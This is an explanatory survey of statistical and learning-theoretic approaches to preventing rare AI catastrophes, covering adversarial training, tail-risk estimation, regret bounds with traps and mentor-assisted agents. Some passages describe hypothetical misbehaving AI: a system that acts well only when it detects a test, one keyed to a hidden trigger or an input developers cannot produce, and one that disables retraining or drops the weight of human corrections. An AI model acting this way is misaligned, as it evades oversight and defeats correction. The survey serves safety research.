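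In 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues used *extreme value theory*, the statistics of unusually large values, to estimate the risk of rare harmful outputs. According to Parulekar and Liu, they extrapolate from the probabilities for individual requests in a small evaluation to the risk at deployment scale. Suppose the highest probability of a harmful output is typically one in 100 million among ten requests, one in ten million among a hundred and one in a million among a thousand. If the trend continues, the highest among a million requests will be about one in a thousand.

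Small errors in the trend grow quickly over such a distance. If each tenfold increase in requests raises the highest probability by a factor of 20 instead of the predicted 10, the forecast for a million requests is eight times too low.

Angell and colleagues point out a second source of error. Because sampling required a lot of compute, Jones and colleagues used the probability of one fixed, hand-written harmful answer in place of the probability of any harmful answer. A model can usually express the same harmful content in many ways, so the probability of that one answer may be far lower than the total.

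Angell and colleagues replaced this proxy with their own estimates and tested the forecasts on their reworded requests. They used 30% of the requests to predict the highest risks among the other 70%. The predictions were close, but the test was fairly easy because the second group was little more than twice as large as the first and mostly contained other wordings of the same requests.

This kind of forecast also carries no guarantee. Suppose one user in 100,000 writes in a style that switches off a model's refusals. A thousand test requests have a 1% chance of including that style. If they don't include it, the forecast for a million requests can stay at one in a thousand, even though about ten of those requests will almost certainly lead to a harmful answer.

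### Learning with catastrophes

Correcting a model after each error may be enough when the errors do little damage, but this doesn't work if the first failure is a disaster. In 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a framework for this case, *learning with catastrophes*.

An agent acts in a series of episodes, each of which leaves a record of what it observed and did. During training, the developer can ask an *oracle*, such as a team of human experts, whether a given record is catastrophic, even if the situation is invented. The oracle is too slow to check actions during real use. The agent fails completely if it ever causes a real catastrophe, and otherwise the developer judges it by how well it does its task.

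Christiano assumes that some policy never leads to a catastrophe, whatever the environment does. This requires the oracle to judge the agent's decisions, not just their results. If an asteroid destroyed a city while the agent was controlling the traffic lights, an oracle that judged only results would report a catastrophe that no policy could have prevented.

With unlimited computing power, the learner could solve the problem without assuming that future situations resemble past ones. Before each episode, it would test the agent in every possible environment, add any catastrophic record to the training data as an example of what not to do, and repeat until no catastrophes remained. But the number of possible environments grows exponentially with the length of an episode.

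*Adversarial training* replaces this exhaustive search with an adversary, a person or program that looks for situations in which the agent fails. This can find failures that random sampling would almost never find. If the adversary makes 10,000 independent attempts against a fixed agent without success, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the same adversary's next attempt has at most a 0.03% chance of success.

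The bound doesn't cover a different adversary or the situations the agent will meet in use. If each new kind of failure takes twice as long to find as the last, users who put in a thousand times more effort than the developers will find about ten kinds the developers never saw.

### What adversarial training achieved

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues tested this approach in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). They define *high-stakes reliability* as avoiding even a single catastrophic failure during use. They used injuries to fictional characters as a harmless stand-in for catastrophes. One language model continued three-sentence story excerpts, and a second, the classifier, filtered out continuations that seemed to contain an injury. A failure was an injury that the classifier let through.

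Contractors wrote examples that fooled the classifier, and a language model paraphrased them. The contractors then looked for more examples using a tool that suggested wording changes. After the classifier was trained on all these examples, the average time to find a failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. But the contractors still found failures, so an attacker with about twice as much time could expect to find as many as before.

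Adversarial training made no measurable difference to the classifier's miss rate on ordinary stories. Among 100,033 random examples, people labelled 2,447 as containing an injury, and the classifier missed two of these both before and after the training. This gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.26% on its miss rate. Halving the miss rate would have reduced the expected number of misses only from two to one, a difference too small to detect. Confirming a miss rate of at most one in a million would have taken about three million injury examples with no misses.

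The low miss rate meant that the classifier also rejected about a quarter of the harmless continuations. The people who compared the stories found them no worse, because the first model could write another continuation after a rejection. That many false alarms might be unacceptable in a filter for medical advice, where there may be only one right answer.

*Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022) explains that Redwood originally had a more ambitious aim, which was a system that, as far as the team could tell, never produced an injury. They didn't achieve this, although the remaining failures seemed less blatant on average. In one researcher's small comparison, the worst example before the training mentioned a lost hand, while the worst one afterwards only implied that a character's father had died.

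### Estimating risk without a failing input

Adversarial training can't correct a failure that no adversary finds. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (Alignment Research Center, 2024) argues that we may not need to find one. It treats a team of attackers as a process that generates inputs, and proposes estimating the probability that this process produces a failure, even if it has never produced one.

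Wu and Hilton give an example from cryptography. The function SHA-256 turns any text into 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find a text that produces a chosen result. If a model fails only when its input produces one particular result, no known practical search will find a failing input. But if we treat the bits as fair coin tosses, we can estimate the failure rate at 1 in 2^256.

For a neural network, the estimate would have to come from its internal structure. The Alignment Research Center imagines a detector that classifies an action as catastrophic only if it is extreme in 20 respects at once. If a separate feature of the network causes each extreme, and each feature is active on one input in a hundred, multiplying the 20 probabilities gives 10^−40.

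This calculation is accurate only if the features are independent. A hidden trigger could activate all 20 features together on one input in a billion, which would make the true probability 10^31 times the estimate. Measuring the features one by one would not reveal the trigger, because each would still be active on about one input in a hundred. A useful method would have to detect the common cause.

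The estimate would not have to be very accurate, however. The Alignment Research Center is most concerned about a system that behaves well whenever it detects a test and causes harm at other times. Such a system would occasionally mistake a test for real use and cause harm, perhaps once in a trillion tests. A benign system would be far less likely to take a complicated catastrophic action by accident. If that probability is 10^−40, even an estimate that is wrong by a factor of a billion would be enough to distinguish the two.

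An estimate that doesn't need a failing input could also be used in training. Wu and Hilton suggest adjusting the model to reduce the estimated probability of harm. With importance sampling, this is essentially adversarial training, because the estimate depends on the failures that the sampler finds. Activation extrapolation could also reduce risks for which nobody has an example. However, training may exploit errors in the estimate. For example, it could make *a* and *b* each large less often but large together more often. The QLD estimate could then fall while the real risk stayed the same or rose.

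The Alignment Research Center describes several obstacles to such estimates. One possible method approximates the distribution of activations in the first layer, uses it to approximate the distribution in the second, and continues to the output. This discards information about how the network computed each value. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no answer, and the next layer computes the same answer again and checks that the two match. They always match, but a method without this information will treat the two answers as independent coin tosses and estimate a 50% chance of a match.

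Exact calculation isn't a general solution, because it is at least as hard as the 3-SAT puzzles that limit strict verification. We can still make a reasonable estimate for such puzzles. Random true-or-false values satisfy a clause with three different variables 7/8 of the time, so they should satisfy three clauses about 67% of the time if the clauses are independent. In the Alignment Research Center's three-clause example, the exact figure is 62.5%. Such estimates work well on average for randomly chosen puzzles but can fail badly for designed ones. Training selects a network for particular behaviour, so an estimate that treats the network as random could also be badly wrong.

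By 2026, according to Parulekar and Liu, Wilson Wu and colleagues, including Hilton and Christiano, could estimate the average output of wide random networks more efficiently than by sampling, in some cases even for rare events. These networks were untrained, and their inputs followed a normal distribution. For trained language models, the Alignment Research Center reported in 2024 that its approach had not yet outperformed importance sampling.

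Even a perfect estimate would depend on the detector C and the distribution D. The Alignment Research Center suggests using a weaker but trusted AI system as the detector and giving it more time to examine each action. If the stronger system can take harmful actions that the weaker one can't recognize, the estimated risk could be zero while the real risk is high. A system could also wait to act harmfully until it receives an input that the developers can't produce themselves, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that is likely to take years to solve. If D assigns that input zero probability, even an exact calculation of the risk under D will leave it out.

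## A regret bound in a world with irreversible mistakes

An error bound or a test record describes a system that has finished training. An agent that learns while it works makes its mistakes in the real world, and each action also changes the situations it meets next. The usual guarantee for such an agent is a bound on its regret. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) proves a well-known one for the UCRL2 algorithm.

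### Learning by optimism

The world in the theorem is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). It has a finite number S of states, with A possible actions in each. When the agent takes an action, it receives a random reward between 0 and 1 and moves to a random new state. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action, and they never change. For a cleaning robot, the state could be the room it is in and its battery level, and the reward could be the amount of dirt it picks up.

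The agent knows the states and actions but not the probabilities. UCRL2 learns them in four steps:

1. Estimate the average reward and the transition probabilities for every combination of state and action from the data so far.
2. Put a margin of error around each estimate, which shrinks as the agent tries that combination more often. Every MDP within these margins counts as plausible.
3. Find the plausible MDP that offers the highest average reward, and follow the best policy for it.
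4. Once the agent has doubled its number of tries of some combination, return to step 1.

Step 3 applies a principle called *optimism in the face of uncertainty*. If the robot has never been in the attic, UCRL2 assigns the attic the highest possible reward and sends the robot there. If that value is too high, the visit provides data that make it less plausible.

Let g be the highest average reward per step that any policy can earn in the long run. The regret after T steps is Tg minus the agent's total reward. For every MDP with a finite *diameter* D, which the proof below explains, Jaksch and colleagues showed that

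Pr [ for every starting state and every T > 1: regret ≤ 34·D·S·√(A·T·ln(T/δ)) ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The randomness comes from the rewards and transitions, while the MDP is fixed. "For every T" is inside the probability, so the bound holds for all T simultaneously. The bound is sublinear because √T grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per step goes to zero.

This can take a long time. With 10 states, 10 actions, a diameter of 20 and δ = 1%, the bound is higher than T for the first 13 billion steps, which makes it vacuous because no agent can lose more than one point per step. After a trillion steps, it limits the average loss to 0.12 points per step. Jaksch and colleagues also proved that for every algorithm there is an MDP in which the expected regret is at least 0.015·√(DSAT). For the same sizes, this lower bound is only about 76,000 points after 13 billion steps. The constants therefore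 leave a lot of room for improvement, but no algorithm can do much better than √T in every MDP of a given size.

### Where the proof needs a way back

The diameter D is the average time the fastest policy takes to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where that time is longest. In a row of five rooms where each attempt to move to the next room succeeds half the time, D is 8. If the robot can fall down a staircase that it cannot climb, D is infinite because no policy leads back up.

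The proof uses D to limit how much future reward a robot can lose by starting in the wrong place. A robot in the cellar can get to the kitchen in at most D steps on average, missing at most one point per step, and then earn whatever a robot that started in the kitchen can earn. Starting in the cellar is therefore worth at most D points less in future rewards than starting in the kitchen. The same argument works for the optimistic MDP that UCRL2 uses for planning, because the true transitions are among its options.

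The form of the bound follows from adding up the errors. After n tries of an action in a state, the error in the estimated transition probabilities is roughly √(S/n), if we ignore constants and logarithms. A planning mistake caused by this error reduces the total reward by at most about D times the error. The sum 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n is at most 2√n, and the T steps are spread over SA combinations of state and action, so the errors add up to about √S · √(SAT). Multiplying by D gives DS√(AT). If D is infinite, this product is infinite and there is no bound.

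A very large diameter is almost as bad. If the robot acts once a second and its owner takes a month to retrieve it from the bottom of the stairs, D is at least 2.6 million. With 10 states and 10 actions, the bound then stays vacuous for about 13 trillion years.

D can also be infinite for a harmless reason. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, point out that designers often include states the agent can never reach. In the video game Breakout, for example, a wall with a single hole in the middle is a valid image, but it cannot arise from a complete wall. An optimistic algorithm assigns high rewards to such states and keeps trying to reach them, so its regret grows in proportion to T. Their algorithm, TUCRL, rules out a transition after the agent has tried the action often enough without seeing it, though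 it reconsiders periodically. Its regret again grows roughly with √T, and depends on the diameter of the reachable part rather than on D. But the analysis assumes that the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach, which excludes traps.

### Two worlds and one choice

No better algorithm can remove that assumption. Suppose an agent has to choose between two buttons it has never tried. In the first world, the left button gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the right button gives 0. In the second world, the rewards are swapped. No later action has any effect in either world.

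Before its choice, the agent sees the same things in both worlds, so it must press the left button with the same probability p in both. It therefore ruins itself with probability 1 − p in the first world and p in the second. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. A ruined agent has regret T after T steps, so the expected regret in at least one of the worlds is at least T/2. A sublinear bound that covers both worlds therefore can't hold with probability above 50%.

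More intelligence or computing power wouldn't help the agent, because it has no data from which to work out the answer. Realizability wouldn't help either, because the agent would face the same problem even if it knew that these were the only two possible worlds.

An agent can avoid ruin by waiting, but it still accumulates regret. Suppose a third button lets the agent delay its choice and gives a reward of 0.5 for each step it waits. Each step of waiting adds 0.5 to the regret in both worlds. After the choice, each step adds 1 in one world and nothing in the other. The expected regrets in the two worlds therefore add up to T, however long the agent waits. If the reward for waiting were 0.9, an agent that waited forever would be safe and collect most of the available reward, but its regret would still grow in proportion to T. A designer who cares mostly about avoiding ruin might choose this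 agent anyway.

The agent needs outside information. This could be a prior that 99 out of 100 such worlds are of the first kind. Pressing the left button then fails only 1% of the time, on average over that prior. The information could also come from a trusted mentor who has seen the buttons before, as the next section describes.

Low-probability traps cause a similar problem. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps, but each trip carries a 1% chance that someone in a crowd destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns about 89 points per trip on average, compared with 80 for the safe one. But a robot that always takes the direct route completes only 99 deliveries on average before it is destroyed, earning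 8,910 points. The safe route earns more than that in 112 trips. A robot that doesn't know about the crowd can't learn of the risk in time from its own trips, because the first evidence of the risk is the robot's destruction. The owner of a thousand robots could learn of it by losing a few, but only because losing one robot isn't a catastrophe for the owner.

### Agents for every computable world

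Real environments rarely have just a few states that the agent can observe completely, so theorists also study agents that can handle any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. The best-known is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It is a Bayesian agent with a *universal prior*, which gives every such environment a positive weight. It always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but it shows what an ideal Bayesian learner would do.

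Laurent Orseau showed that AIXI does not eventually act optimally in every computable environment, disproving a conjecture recounted in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, then showed how badly AIXI can fail with an unfortunate prior. They start with any universal prior and any computable policy, such as "stay in this room", and add a world that behaves exactly as the original prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent deviates from it. They call the result a *dogmatic prior*.

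Suppose that staying in the room gives a reward of 0.1 per step, and that the dogmatic world has 20 times the weight of all the others together. Even if leaving would earn the maximum reward of 1 forever in every other world, leaving has an expected value of only 1/21, or about 0.048 per step, so the agent stays. Its observations in the room never change the 20 to 1 ratio, because the dogmatic world and the original prior make the same predictions there. If the true world gives a reward of 1 outside the room, the agent loses 0.9 per step forever.

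The prior gives the true world positive weight in this example, so realizability holds. AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but generally not of the actions it avoids. Leike and Hutter built the dogmatic prior to make their point, and a more natural prior might work much better. But nobody has found a universal prior that is clearly the right one, and without further assumptions about the prior, AIXI is not guaranteed to succeed even in ordinary MDPs. Leike and Hutter also prove that every policy, including one that always stays in the room, is *Pareto optimal* in the class of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one.

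Adding exploration can solve the problem of an agent that never leaves the room. With *Thompson sampling*, for example, the agent samples a world from its posterior, acts for a while as if that world were true, and then samples again. It can still sample any world that its experience hasn't ruled out, including worlds in which leaving the room is a good idea.

The cost of such exploration is the subject of a theorem by Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. Let V(h) be the agent's expected future reward after a history h, normalized to lie between 0 and 1, and let V*(h) be the highest value that any policy could achieve from that point. An agent has *strong asymptotic optimality* if, in every computable environment,

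V*(h) − V(h) → 0 with probability 1

as the history gets longer. In the weak version, only the average of this difference over time has to go to zero. The theorem says that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either cause any given event or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or "incapacitated". Cohen and colleagues use this word because an agent in the real world that has no means of destroying itself has probably lost many other abilities as well.

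To see why, suppose the agent eventually gives up on some sequence of actions. Some computable world would have produced the same history, but there the next attempt at this sequence leads to nearly the maximum reward forever. The agent would never find this out, so it wouldn't be asymptotically optimal in that world. An asymptotically optimal agent therefore has to keep trying every sequence whenever a recognizable kind of opportunity keeps coming back. If each attempt carries at least a 1% risk of destruction, the chance of surviving a thousand of them is at most about 1 in 23,000, and the chance of surviving infinitely many is zero.

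The theorem assumes that the true environment doesn't offer nearly the maximum reward forever. If it did, an agent receiving that reward could stop exploring because it would have nothing better to look for. But Cohen and colleagues note that the result applies to all existing asymptotically optimal agents even without this assumption.

The theorem doesn't establish when the agent will be destroyed, which could be in a year or in a billion years. It also depends on the agent treating every computable world as possible. An engineer who knows that a robot can't survive a fall from the roof can exclude all the worlds in which jumping off leads to great rewards. The theorem rules out an agent that needs no such knowledge. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) conclude in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that an agent in a fully general environment can't guarantee safety on its own and needs some external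 guidance. Their agent combines such guidance with deliberate pessimism about new situations, which a later section covers.

### Optimal at the bottom of the stairs

An agent can be asymptotically optimal even after an irreversible mistake, because V*(h) is the best that any policy can do *from the agent's present position*. Once the robot is at the bottom of the stairs, no policy can earn anything, so the difference between the best policy and the robot's is zero, and the robot counts as acting optimally. In the example with two buttons, every agent that eventually makes a choice is asymptotically optimal, even one that always picks the wrong button.

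UCRL2's regret doesn't have this problem, because it compares the agent's total reward with what the best policy earns on that policy's own path. Jaksch and colleagues contrast this with an earlier definition that measures the shortfall along the learner's path. By that definition, the robot at the bottom of the stairs adds no further regret, however long it lies there. An agent can therefore have an early catastrophe and still count as becoming optimal, unless the comparison starts before its first mistake.

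Assuming finite diameter makes the mathematics easier, but it also excludes the traps that make the real problem dangerous. Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the common assumption that noise is normally distributed. An algorithm designed for normal noise usually does only slightly worse when the real noise is different. But an algorithm designed for a world without traps may fail catastrophically in a world that has them, because it isn't designed to avoid them.

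### Decisions with low stakes

Some uses of AI may come close enough to a world without traps. Paul Christiano, whose work on learning with catastrophes appeared in the last section, also describes the opposite case, *low-stakes alignment*. A situation is low-stakes if nobody cares much about any small number of decisions, so only average behaviour over a long period matters.

In his formal version, an AI system makes T decisions one after another. Let U_t(y) be the expected utility if the system gives output y at decision t and all its later outputs are *aligned*, meaning that they are what a system of similar ability would do if it served its users' interests. Two other quantities describe the stakes:

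- ρ is the largest possible difference between U_t(y) and U_t(y′) for any two outputs at the same decision, or the most that one bad output can cost.
- k is the *latency*. The developer can train the system on everything up to decision t before it makes decision t + k.

The target is a total utility within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned system would achieve, where O means "up to a constant factor".

Suppose a company retrains its system every night and we treat each day's output as one decision, so k is 1 and ρ is the most harm a day of bad output could cause. Over a year, √365 is about 19, so the target limits the total loss to a constant times the loss from 19 of the worst possible days. Over ten years, or 3,650 days, the 19 becomes about 60. This may be acceptable if the worst possible day costs the company some refunds, but the limit offers no useful protection if such a day could destroy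 the company or a city.

A bound on average performance is enough in the low-stakes case because U_t already includes the later effects of each output. The total shortfall is therefore the sum of the shortfalls at individual decisions, none of which can exceed ρ. UCRL2's diameter, D, similarly limits the loss from one wrong action. An agent that behaves optimally afterward loses at most about D points, since it can always get back to where it should have been.

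Distribution shift also does limited damage. If users start asking new kinds of questions, the system may answer badly until the developer retrains it, but by assumption the bad answers in that period don't do much harm. Jaksch and colleagues prove a similar result for MDPs that change a limited number of times. If UCRL2 restarts on a suitable schedule and the diameter stays bounded, its regret grows roughly as T^(2/3), which is worse than √T but still sublinear.

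### Why neural networks might behave this way

Developers train neural networks by *stochastic gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss on recent examples. This method has a proven regret bound proportional to √T if the loss is *convex*, or shaped like a bowl, so that moving downhill always leads towards the lowest point. The loss of a neural network is not convex, so the proof doesn't apply.

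Christiano expects a similar result anyway. He accepts that training may miss the best possible network, but argues that this would hold back an unaligned system too, so the right comparison is with the best network that training can find. A good alignment method also needs an explanation of why an aligned network isn't much harder to find than an unaligned one, and he thinks this explanation would supply most of what a regret bound needs. He also thinks the experiments he knows of are broadly consistent with such a bound. These are reasons to expect good average performance, but they don't give a value for the constant or for δ, so the result isn't a probabilistic guarantee in the sense used here.

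The argument also requires an objective that measures U_t correctly. Nobody can calculate the full effect of most decisions, and some effects become clear only years later. If the developer trains on a proxy, the regret bound applies to the proxy. Christiano describes the low-stakes case partly to separate the problem of finding a good objective from that of preventing rare disasters.

Decisions that are low-stakes in this sense can still add up to a disaster. Christiano imagines a world in which safeguards make every big change take thousands of small steps over many days. If people can't understand the individual steps, the situation could get steadily worse without any single decision mattering much.

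The setting leaves out any system that could quickly corrupt its own training or take resources out of human control. A single decision to disable the retraining process could cause far more damage than ρ, because nobody could correct it later. The setting also leaves out cases where many small decisions fail together, so splitting a large project into a million steps doesn't make it low-stakes if one flaw can affect most of the steps before anyone retrains the system. Christiano's condition accounts for this by requiring ρk, the total damage possible before retraining, to be small.

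### Learners that rewrite their own learning

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) object in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that regret bounds assume a fixed rule for updating and a fixed set of hypotheses. An agent that can modify itself might change both. For example, an agent that learns from both its success at a task and corrections from people could gradually reduce the weight of the corrections to zero. It would keep updating and might get better at its task, but the corrections would no longer have any effect. A tendency to adopt changes that improve its score would be enough to cause this, even if the agent had no goal of resisting people.

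The mathematical part of the objection is right. UCRL2's bound holds for an agent that runs UCRL2, so it no longer applies if the agent replaces its estimates or margins of error. We can also describe such a change as a trap if we treat the learner's update rule as part of the state. An agent that sets the weight of corrections to zero then enters a state from which no correction can bring it back.

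The evidence that this happens in practice is weak. In what they call a toy example, Wang and colleagues trained a small classifier on artificial data, either stopping at a fixed limit or continuing beyond it. Accuracy was 91.7% for the version that stopped and 91.5% for the one that continued. A later round of corrections improved accuracy on new correction examples by 0.50 and 0.44 percentage points respectively, but the reported uncertainty in each gain is more than five times the difference between the two. Neither version modified its own update rule, so the experiment tests the effect of longer training rather than of self-modification.

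One proposal would allow an agent to change itself only if the change preserves its ability to learn from corrections, and would put the mechanism enforcing this outside the agent's control. Christiano's conditions already exclude an agent that can quickly corrupt its training. A slow loss of sensitivity to corrections is harder to exclude, because each change may do little harm and the loss may not show in the system's ordinary performance before someone needs to correct it.

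## An agent that can ask a mentor for help

A *mentor*, a trusted person or policy, can give an agent the outside information it needs to avoid traps. But if the mentor has to choose every action, the agent is little use. Researchers have therefore looked for agents that can ask less and less often and still stay safe.

### Earlier attempts

*Online Learning 2*, a forum post, describes researcher Jessica Taylor's idea of having a learner make its worst mistakes where they do no harm. It models the task as a *bandit* problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, here policies, and sees only the result of the one it picked. During an exploration phase, the learner may pick dangerous policies, because they are only run in a simulation or evaluated by human overseers. In the deployment phase, it must use a policy that almost never causes a catastrophe.

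If a catastrophe counts a million times as much as an ordinary reward, a standard bandit algorithm needs a vast number of trials, for the same reason that Hoeffding's inequality requires many samples when losses vary so widely. Taylor's solution, like importance sampling, is to draw inputs from a distribution in which dangerous ones are more common. Here, that distribution is a guess about which inputs are dangerous. It must give every dangerous input at least a known fraction of the probability that input has in the true distribution of dangerous inputs. Taylor concedes that a good enough guess may be very hard to find, and that the method fails if the agent can escape from the simulation.

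A later version of the model has no separate exploration phase. Over T steps, the learner's regret and its number of exploratory steps both grow roughly as T^(5/6). But the learner needs estimates of how often to check for danger. No estimate can be too low, and their sum can't be much too high.

Vanessa Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves a regret bound, apparently the first of its kind, for an agent that can ask a mentor for help in a world with traps. The agent can *delegate* a step, letting the mentor act in its place. Kosoy assumes that the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. An agent that delegates often enough will probably see the best action, and can treat it as safe because the mentor took it. The agent can therefore eventually do better than a mentor who takes the best action only one time in a hundred.

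This bound requires a finite number of possible environments, each with a finite number of states. The agent could therefore eventually ask about every state. But an assistant that reads X-rays will probably never see exactly the same image twice, so it has to apply the mentor's answers to new cases.

### Survival as a product

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, developed a model that allows infinitely many inputs. At each step t, the agent sees an input x_t and either chooses an action y_t or asks the mentor. If it asks, it learns the mentor's action for that input and takes it. The *payoff* μ_t(x_t, y_t) is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe at that step, provided that none has happened before. The probability of getting through all T steps is therefore the product of the payoffs. If π^m is the mentor's policy, the regret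 is

R_T = ∏ μ_t(x_t, π^m(x_t)) − ∏ μ_t(x_t, y_t),

where both products run from step 1 to step T. For example, if the mentor would get through a run with 99% probability and the agent with 96%, the regret is 0.03.

The agent never sees the payoffs. This is realistic, because we can observe whether an action caused a catastrophe but not how likely it was to do so. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers.

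A sublinear bound on the expected number of catastrophic errors would be far too weak here. Suppose that an agent's risk adds up to √T, the usual rate for regret. Over 10,000 steps, this allows an average risk of 1% per step, and the chance of survival is then

0.99^10,000 ≈ 2 × 10^−44.

Over a million steps, the average risk falls to 0.1%, so by the usual standard the agent has improved. But its chance of surviving the whole run is about 3 in 10^435. Plaut and colleagues therefore require *subconstant* regret, meaning that total regret, not just average regret, goes to zero as the planned run gets longer.

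### Using an answer for a similar case

The agent needs some reason to believe that an answer about one input is useful for another. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*. They describe each input by n numbers, or features, and assume that there is a constant L such that, for all inputs x and x′ and at every step t,

|μ_t(x, π^m(x)) − μ_t(x, π^m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two inputs. The first term on the left is the payoff on the present input, x, of the mentor's action for x. The second is the payoff, also on x, of the action the mentor would take for x′.

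Suppose a doctor has told the agent to wait and watch a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, and the next patient has a 3 mm spot that is otherwise similar. If L is 0.02 per millimetre, waiting again raises the chance of a catastrophe by at most 0.2 percentage points compared with what the doctor would have done.

### Why a mentor and similarity are not enough

Even with this assumption, an agent that rarely asks for help can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe that its mentor would certainly have avoided. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the share of steps at which an agent asks goes to zero, its worst-case expected regret goes to 1.

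For example, suppose inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, there are two possible actions, and L is 1. An opponent divides the range into 10 billion equal sections and tosses a coin for each to decide which action is right there. The right action never causes a catastrophe. The wrong one is also harmless at the edges of the section, but its risk rises to 1 in 20 billion in the middle, the highest this construction allows without violating local generalization.

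An agent that asks 100 million questions in a trillion steps learns nothing about at least 99% of the sections. In those sections it chooses the wrong action about half the time, and each wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40 billion. Over the whole run, the agent's chance of surviving is about 4 in a million.

The construction works because there are far more sections than questions, but far fewer sections than steps. With only a few thousand sections, the agent could ask about each one. With a trillion sections, each mistake would carry so little risk that even an agent that was always wrong would have at least a 61% chance of survival.

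The opponent can use more sections for a longer run, so the mentor's rule can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues had to limit this complexity to get a positive result.

### Mentors whose rule the agent can learn

In the positive theorem, the mentor's policy belongs to a class of policies, Π, that the agent knows in advance. The class must be simple by one of two measures:

- Its *VC dimension* is the size of the largest set of inputs on which its policies can produce every possible combination of answers. The class of rules "operate if the spot is larger than c" has a VC dimension of 1, since no such rule recommends an operation for a small spot but not for a larger one.
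- Its *Littlestone dimension* is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent who chooses the inputs can force on the best learner that knows the class. For the same rules it is infinite, because the opponent can always choose a size halfway between the largest spot known to need no operation and the smallest known to need one.

A finite Littlestone dimension is enough for any sequence of inputs. A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are *σ-smooth*, which means that an opponent may choose the distribution of each input but cannot make any set of inputs more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be under a uniform distribution. If d is the relevant dimension and w is the largest distance between two inputs, the theorem for two actions gives

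expected regret = O( (dL/σ) · T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T ),

expected questions = O( T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) · ((d/σ) · log T + w^n) ).

In the Littlestone case, the theorem holds without σ. As T grows, both the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question go to zero. The randomness comes from the agent's choices and, in the smooth case, also from the inputs. The bound holds for every mentor policy in the class and every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues also extended the result to more than two actions.

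Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Replace Π with a finite list of policies that includes a close match for every policy in Π. Give each policy on the list the same weight.
2. At a small, randomly chosen share of the steps, ask the mentor and reduce the weight of every policy that would have given a different answer.
3. At the other steps, draw a policy from the list with probability proportional to its weight, and look at the action it recommends.
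4. Among the stored inputs for which the mentor chose that same action, find the one nearest to the present input. If it is farther away than a threshold r, ask the mentor and store the input with the answer.
5. Otherwise, take the recommended action.

Steps 2 and 3 are a version of *Hedge*, a standard algorithm for learning which policy to follow. Step 4 makes the agent ask for help unless the mentor has already chosen the recommended action for a similar input.

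### Few mistakes, each with a small cost

The proof separately bounds the number of mistakes and the loss from each one. If we ignore constants and logarithms, Hedge recommends an action that differs from the mentor's on at most about T^(1/(2n+1)) steps. When the agent takes such an action without asking, the mentor has already chosen that action for an input within distance r of the current one. By local generalization, the loss from the mistake is at most L·r. With r = T^(−2/(2n+1)), multiplying the two limits gives the bound on regret.

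To get from individual steps to the product, Plaut and colleagues prove that if the agent's payoff is never higher than the mentor's, the gap between the products is at most the sum of the gaps at the individual steps. If the agent does better at some steps, that only reduces the regret. This inequality plays the same role as the union bound in earlier proofs.

The agent must also avoid asking too often about unfamiliar inputs. If Hedge's recommendation was wrong, the question counts towards the limit on mistakes. If it was right, the input must be at least r away from every other input in this group with the same mentor action. Only a limited number of points can be that far apart in a bounded space, so these questions become rarer as the space fills up.

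The table shows how the limits change if we set all the constants and w to 1 and ignore logarithms.

| Planned steps | Features | Mistakes | Cost of each | Total regret | Steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 100 | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |
| 1 billion | 1 | 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 3% |
| 1 trillion | 1 | 10,000 | 0.000001% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1 trillion | 10 | 4 | 7% | 27% | 52% |

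With one feature, the number of mistakes grows, but the loss from each one shrinks faster. With ten features, the method is hardly useful even over a trillion steps. Halving the regret would require about two million times as many steps, because the stored answers must cover a ten-dimensional space.

Plaut and colleagues also describe a simpler method for a single feature, with a bound that has no hidden constants. The agent divides the range of inputs into short intervals, asks the mentor once in each, and reuses the answer for the rest of the interval. If an interval gets many inputs, the agent splits it in half and asks again. Suppose inputs lie between 0 and 1, L is 1, and the mentor's action changes only once, at some threshold. For a million steps, one choice of interval length gives a regret of at most 0.4% with at most about 158,000 questions. If a thousand hospitals each ran such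 an agent, these bounds would still allow four more catastrophes on average than with the mentors, and about 158 million questions.

### The length of the run

Total regret can go to zero only because the agent knows T in advance. For a longer run, it sets a smaller threshold r and is more cautious from the first step. Running an agent for a million steps when it was set up for a thousand doesn't make it safer.

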